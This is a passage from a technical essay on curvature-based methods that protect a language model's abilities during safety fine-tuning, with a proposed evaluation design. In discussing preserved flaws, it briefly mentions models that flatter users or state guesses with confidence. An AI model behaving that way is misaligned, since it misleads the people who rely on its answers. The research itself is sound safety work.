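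*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) bases a method on the same idea to protect safety during later training. The method identifies the tokens that matter for safety by comparing the probabilities from an aligned model and its base version, then constrains the model's predictions most strongly on those tokens. In tests on four model families, with up to 10% harmful examples in the training data, attack success ranged from 5.75% to 9.27% on one benchmark and from 13.5% to 29.5% on another. The method constrains outputs directly, without measuring curvature, but a developer could weight tokens the same way in a Fisher matrix.

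### When loss and behaviour disagree

Even with good reference data, curvature protects only the loss, and similar rises in loss can have very different effects on behaviour. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with Balanced Subnet, a method that trains a mask to remove memorised text. They tuned both edits to damage the prediction of ordinary text by a similar amount, and the average loss per token rose by 0.18 with their edit and 0.21 with Balanced Subnet. But GSM8K accuracy fell to 44.7% with their edit and only to 61.0% with Balanced Subnet. A comparison of the losses alone would have suggested that their edit was slightly safer for general ability.

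This can happen because the loss is averaged over all the tokens in a solution. Suppose a solution has 80 tokens, and the probability of one crucial digit falls from 0.9 to 0.4 while the probability of a wrong digit rises to 0.6. The loss on the correct digit rises by 0.81, but the average over the solution rises by only 0.01. A model that always picks the most likely token now gets the problem wrong.

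Curvature also protects some behaviours that don't matter. A model that switches from "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" to a shorter refusal has changed its outputs a great deal without becoming less safe. A penalty or projection will resist the new wording as it would a harmful change. During safety training, this could use up much of the permitted change on unimportant differences.

### Preserving flaws along with abilities

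A method based on the Gauss-Newton matrix preserves a model's current behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is right. If a model often flatters its users or states guesses with confidence, the parameters behind those habits may have high curvature on general reference text, and the method will then hinder training meant to remove them.

There is some evidence that parts of a model reduce its safety. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the lowest safety scores from Llama-2-7B-chat, the model became slightly better at resisting attacks that manipulate how it selects tokens, and its general accuracy stayed above 0.5. Deleting weights at random made it less safe. A method that preserved all of the model's current behaviour would also have preserved whatever effect the low-scoring weights had.

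Because curvature is averaged over many examples, a curvature method is likely to protect widespread flaws and leave isolated ones, like isolated facts, open to change. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. Before editing, the classifier reproduced 81.6% of the wrong labels. Deleting flat components reduced this to 3.5% and raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. The memorised errors were in flat directions because each concerned a single image.

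Developers can reduce the risk by filtering the reference data to leave out prompts on which the model already behaves badly, or by protecting only answers they have checked. Filtering helps only where the good and bad behaviour depend on different directions. If a model answers harmful and harmless chemistry questions through the same mechanism, protecting the harmless answers will also make the harmful ones harder to remove.

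### Testing behaviours outside the reference data

Tests on behaviours that the reference data leave out would show how serious these problems are. The CrispEdit experiments come close to such a test, but they used factual edits rather than safety training. Niu and colleagues provide a hint about safety training. Their reference data left out ordinary instructions, and Llama's score on those instructions fell by three points.

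A fuller test would start with a list of perhaps 20 common and rare behaviours, including obscure facts, multi-step arithmetic, less widely spoken languages and harmless requests that sound harmful. Researchers would measure curvature on half of the list, run safety training with protection based on those measurements, and score the model on the other half. They would then swap the halves and repeat, so that every behaviour is left out of the curvature measurement once.

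The comparison needs several versions of the training, all stopped at the same attack success rate:

- No protection.
- Projection away from the sharp directions of the reference data.
- Projection away from the same number of random directions.
- Ordinary training followed by averaging with the original weights.

Random directions show whether curvature matters or only the number of directions removed. Averaging shows whether a simpler method does as well.

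For each behaviour omitted from the reference data, researchers can estimate how much the finished update d raises the loss by computing ½dᵀG_c d, where G_c is the Gauss-Newton matrix for that behaviour. Comparing this with the same estimate for the reference data directly measures what the protection misses. If the estimate is 0.001 for the reference data and 0.5 for obscure facts, the protection does not cover obscure facts. If both estimates are small but scores still fall, either the quadratic estimate is inaccurate or loss is a poor measure of the behaviour.

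Tests should score answers the model writes itself. The CrispEdit tests use 200 questions per benchmark, which is too few to detect small losses reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 75% to 70%, a test needs about 1,250 questions, or fewer if it compares the same questions before and after training. It should also count how many answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, because average accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change.
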